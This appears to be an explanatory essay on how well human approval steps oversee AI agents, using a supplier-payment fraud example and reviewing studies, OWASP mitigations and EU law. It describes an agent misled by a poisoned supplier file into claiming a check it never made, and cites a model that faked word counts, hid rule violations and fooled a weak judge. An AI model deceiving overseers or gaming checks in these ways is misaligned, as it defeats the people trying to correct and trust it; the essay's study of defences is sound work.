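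The operator's freedom to refuse depends on the company. Suppose the supplier can't be reached until tomorrow and the late fee is €184. On average, waiting saves the company money if the chance of fraud is above 1%. The operator may see it differently, because the late fee and the annoyed supplier are certain, and the payment is probably legitimate. If the company wants operators to hold suspicious payments, it has to accept some late fees without blaming anyone.

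In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn that handing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks context, time or expertise. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, to have enough context, an approver must track the agent's goals, plan, earlier actions and current state, and today's interfaces offer little support for this.

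### Showing what the action will do

A company can have ordinary software, not the agent, describe the action to be approved. The software reads the tool call, looks up the supplier's payment history and writes the approval request: "Pay €18,400 to the account ending 4471. The company has never paid this account. Its last 14 payments to this supplier went to the account ending 0926." The agent may add an explanation underneath, but it can't change or remove those lines. OWASP similarly recommends, in wording that Velida quotes, that users get a plain-language risk summary and "not model-generated rationales".

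Viewing a preview must not change anything. SecureFlag rules out network calls and state changes while the preview is open. Otherwise an attacker could put the harmful step in the preview itself, for instance by making it load an image from a web address that contains confidential data. The software also has to execute exactly the call it displayed. If the agent can change the account number after the operator clicks approve, the payment sent may not be the one the operator approved.

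This remedy is supported more by logic than by experiments. The nearest evidence is the maze study, in which people caught more errors when checking took less effort. The remedy also needs separate software for each kind of action, which is easy to write for a payment, with its three fields, but sometimes impossible for a command that runs a whole program. The history has to come from a place the agent can't edit, such as the bank's list of past payments. If the agent had already replaced the number in the supplier's file, a display based on that file would compare the fraudster's account with itself.

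### Checking through a separate channel

Software can show that an account is new but not who owns it. To confirm the owner, the operator needs a source that neither the agent nor the attacker controls, such as a call to the supplier on a number the company has had for years. Suppose, for illustration, that a fraudulent request has an 80% chance of getting past an operator who only reads it, and that the attacker has a 5% chance of intercepting the call. If the two checks are independent, the payment goes through 4% of the time (0.80 × 0.05). They are not independent if the operator takes the phone number from a file the agent can edit, because one attack can then defeat both.

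Police and banks recommend calling the supplier to check, based on their experience with fraud rather than on trials. The call takes five minutes and sometimes irritates suppliers. It also depends on someone else knowing the answer. A supplier can't confirm that a database is safe to delete, though a colleague who uses it might be able to.

### Asking for the operator's own judgement first

Another approach makes operators think before they see or act on the agent's recommendation. Psychologists call these methods cognitive forcing functions. Clinicians have long used them in the form of checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

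Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test with AI advice in which 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and others saw them only after making their own choice, after clicking a button or after waiting 30 seconds.

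| Picking the ingredient when the AI was wrong | Chose correctly | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | No advice given |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Advice with one of the three forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

Forcing restored a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to the bad advice. But across all the questions, people were about as accurate with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, those averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right. That loss may be acceptable for approving payments to new accounts, but not for approving file renames.

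The 48% figure combines the three designs, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people commit to an answer over making them wait. On the harder task of getting both the ingredient and its replacement right, forcing did not significantly reduce reliance on bad advice. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. If a company lets its operators vote on the approval screen, they could easily choose the least protective one.

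Later tests have been less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an approval step, because its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and a draft it had written. Three of the five writing tasks contained planted errors. Before giving their final verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

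People who examined the assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only when they were compared with people who got the "what if" questions, not with those who got no questions. The paper's adjusted analysis ranks the assumptions group as the least accurate, although that group was the most accurate in the raw figures, and also reverses which tasks were harder. Both reversals would make sense if somebody had coded accuracy backwards. In that case the adjusted result would favour the questions, but this is a guess.

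Other results are negative. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

For the invoice, the software could show the operator only the payment details, ask for a decision, and then reveal the agent's explanation and let the operator change the decision. This is easy to build, and the operator would make the first decision before reading the agent's claim that "I have confirmed the new account". It would not help an operator who has no evidence to judge by.

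### Planting test cases

Harmful requests are hard for an operator to catch partly because they are so rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching cluttered images for target objects missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect to people becoming more reluctant to report a target, but no worse at telling which images contained one. An operator who shifted in the same way would refuse fewer requests, including harmful ones. Several attempts to correct the shift failed, but short bursts of retraining with many targets and immediate feedback worked.

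Similarly, airport screening software inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. An approval system could add a made-up fraudulent invoice to the queue, block the payment whatever the operator clicks, and give feedback immediately.

Planted requests also measure how often an operator catches fraud, which approval rates can't show. An operator who catches 28 of 50 has a catch rate of 56%, give or take about 14 percentage points. At three minutes each, 50 tests take two and a half hours. They have to resemble real fraud closely, or operators will learn to recognise them as tests. The company also needs to check whether operators start refusing more harmless requests. The improvement in visual search may not carry over to invoices, because spotting a knife in an image is different from doubting a plausible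 sentence. Even if it doesn't, the tests would still be useful for measuring the catch rate.

### A second reviewer

A second operator helps most when the two see different evidence, for example when one reads the request and the other phones the supplier. If two operators each catch 56% of harmful requests and judge independently, together they catch 81% (1 − 0.44²). But two people who read the same false sentence don't judge independently, and each may assume that the other has checked. In Skitka's flight simulator, students in pairs followed as many wrong directives as students alone. Adding a second operator can also double the staff time.

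An AI reviewer is cheaper than a human one and doesn't get tired. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people refused about 14%. A gentler design only warns the operator and lets them decide, but the evidence for warnings is mixed. In the HAT-Lab study, Li and colleagues found that people remained unaware of most attacks even when alerts interrupted them.

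Poonsiriwong and colleagues had more success with warnings given during the conversation. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulation such as flattery or pushing a brand. When a separate AI system warned people as soon as it detected manipulation, the share of manipulative recommendations they followed fell from 71.7% to 53.7%. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly reduce that share. Neither did requiring them to respond in writing to each warning, in which case they followed 63.0%.

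The warnings seem to have worked without teaching people to recognise manipulation, since 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. With only about 30 people per group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 18-point drop also covers only manipulative recommendations, so it can't show whether warned participants became more discerning or just more suspicious of everything the chatbot recommended.

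Adding an AI reviewer creates new ways for the check to fail. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that a mistaken monitor can steer people away from accurate information, and that people get used to repeated warnings. The reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both run on the same model. Anthropic sensibly hides the agent's prose from its checker, for the same reason that a second operator shouldn't start from the agent's summary.

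### Training agents to report their own errors

The operator would need much less help if the agent wrote "I did not phone the supplier". OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for getting such statements. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI scores that report only on honesty, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

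The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* describes a model that had to write sentences with set numbers of words. Instead of counting the words, it added figures such as "(12)" to the sentences to make it look as if it had. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the counts. In one training run, the model got better at fooling a weak judge with its answers while its confessions became more accurate.

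In the stress tests, the model broke a rule and hid it in 4.4% of cases. How good that result is depends on how often the model broke rules at all. It hid about 9% of its violations if it broke rules in half of the cases, but 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

Models trained to be honest about small things may become more honest about larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit factual errors, which made them more likely to confess hidden objectives when questioned, even when instructed to conceal them. However, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that misaligned models' reports about themselves can differ from their behavior, depending on their training data, and cautions against relying on self-reports alone.

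An invoice agent that skipped a check can confess to it, because the omission shows in its record. But if the agent trusted a poisoned supplier file, it has nothing to confess, so a confession won't help. An attacker who can alter the agent's inputs may also be able to alter the confession. These results also cover what models write, not whether an operator with forty requests will read the confession and act on it.

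### OWASP's mitigations and the evidence

Velida quotes OWASP's nine mitigations for ASI09 and applies them to his own agent. Researchers have tested some of them on people, though mostly in a related form.

| OWASP's mitigation | What it could mean for the invoice | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation of risky actions | The agent stops before it pays | Yes. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands |
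| Tamper-proof logs | The company can prove what the agent wrote | No known test of their effect on approvals |
| Monitoring of behaviour over time | An alert after the third new account in a week | No known test |
| Risk summaries the model didn't write, and a way to report manipulation | "This account is new", with a report button | In part. Most people in *AI Watchdog* flagged nothing |
| Oversight that rises with risk, cues such as "low certainty", and staff training | An amber light on new accounts | In part. Reliability cues raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points |
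| Proof of where information came from | A link to the email that contained the number | No known test |
| Previews without side effects | A draft payment | No known test |
| Visual warnings, reminders and no emotional language | A red border | In part, with mixed results |
| Alerts when the agent departs from its approved workflow | "The agent skipped the call" | No known test |

A mitigation can be effective even if it hasn't been tested. A preview that can't send money is safe whatever the operator thinks, so it needs software testing more than psychological studies. Mitigations that depend on operators noticing something need trials most, and the effects in existing trials are moderate at best.

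Logs make the other mitigations possible, though they won't help the operator decide in the moment. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording each tool call with its values, its target and whether a person or the software approved it. It also suggests recording the agent's stated plan, so that the company can compare it with what the agent did.

### Spending attention where the risk is

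All of these checks have to fit into the same working hours. Forty requests a day add up to 1,000 in 25 working days, and reviewing them at three minutes each takes 50 hours. Three minutes is too short for the phone call, so every request gets only a shallow review.

The company could instead sort requests by risk. If the riskiest 50 contain 80% of the harmful ones, reviewing each for ten minutes takes about eight hours and leaves time for the call. To estimate the benefit, assume that ten of the 1,000 requests are harmful, that a three-minute review catches half of the harmful requests it covers, and that a ten-minute review catches 90%. All of these numbers are invented.

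| How the operator spends the time | Hours | Harmful requests caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes on every request | 50 | 5.0 |
| Ten minutes on the riskiest 50, which contain 8 harmful ones | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Ten minutes on the riskiest 50, which contain only 3 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| Ten minutes on 50 chosen at random | 8.3 | 0.45 |

Good sorting catches more fraud than a shallow look at everything, in a sixth of the time. But if the sorting puts only three of the harmful requests in the top 50, the other seven go through unreviewed. The two methods catch the same number when the top 50 contain about 56% of the harmful requests. Below that, the shallow look catches more, although it takes six times as long.

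The company can't calculate that percentage from its records, because it doesn't find the fraud in requests that nobody reviews. It can review a random sample of the other 950. If the sorting has left seven harmful requests among them, a sample of 50 has about a 32% chance of including at least one, so the failure could go unnoticed for a few months. Planting test cases is quicker, because the company can see immediately whether the software ranks them as risky.

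Attackers can also exploit the rules that decide which actions a person reviews. A criminal who learns that the company reviews payments above €5,000 can send four invoices for €4,600. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that attackers may exploit approval fatigue where agents generate many small changes, and may time their actions for when there is a flood of alerts. A rule that flags the first payment to a new account is harder to evade than one based on the amount, because the criminal needs the money to go to an account the company hasn't paid before.

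### Whether approval steps mainly shift the blame

Some critics think human oversight protects the organisation more than the public. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest person can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if they had little control over what happened. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

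*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. It concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable by offering a safeguard that doesn't work.

*Accountable partial understanding* calls oversight without adequate evidence an "accountability ritual". The invoice example fits this criticism well. The agent found the account, wrote the misleading explanation and prepared the payment, but an employee's name appears beside "approved" in the log.

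Defenders of approval steps can argue that people do sometimes stop harmful actions. The maintainer in AISI's incident refused the agent's code, and users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans. They can also argue that a company can use an approval to stop a payment without using it to assign blame. The company could promise to bear the loss whenever an operator followed the procedure, which would also make it easier for operators to admit mistakes.

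Anthropic's automated checker caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did, which weakens a third reply, that removing the operator would remove a barrier. If software is the better barrier, an operator kept mainly so that someone can be held responsible is in the position Elish describes.

The criticism is right about approval steps that fail the four conditions, and many probably do, but that doesn't mean companies should abandon them all. Green himself wants institutions to show that the proposed oversight works before they deploy an algorithm. A company could meet much of that demand by planting test cases and publishing the share that reviewers catch. If they caught 14%, it would be hard to blame an employee for approving a real harmful action.

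### Legal duties and official advice

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

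These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only pays suppliers probably falls into neither group, so a company could deploy one without any duty under Article 14.

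The power to disregard the output and the requirement that reviewers have authority come close to giving them the freedom to refuse. Awareness of automation bias is a much weaker safeguard. Skitka's students knew the aid could be wrong, and they still followed most of its wrong directives. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, but for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, it generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

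The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on agents relies less on the approver. It still has a person review, approve and monitor what agents do, but it also tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access or decision-making authority. Some experienced users already work this way. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits in advance and planned jobs with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the results.

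Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention during approval. The company could restrict its agent to paying accounts on the bank's list of past payees, and have an employee phone the supplier before adding any new account. The agent could still write "I have confirmed the new account", but it couldn't pay that account until the employee added it.
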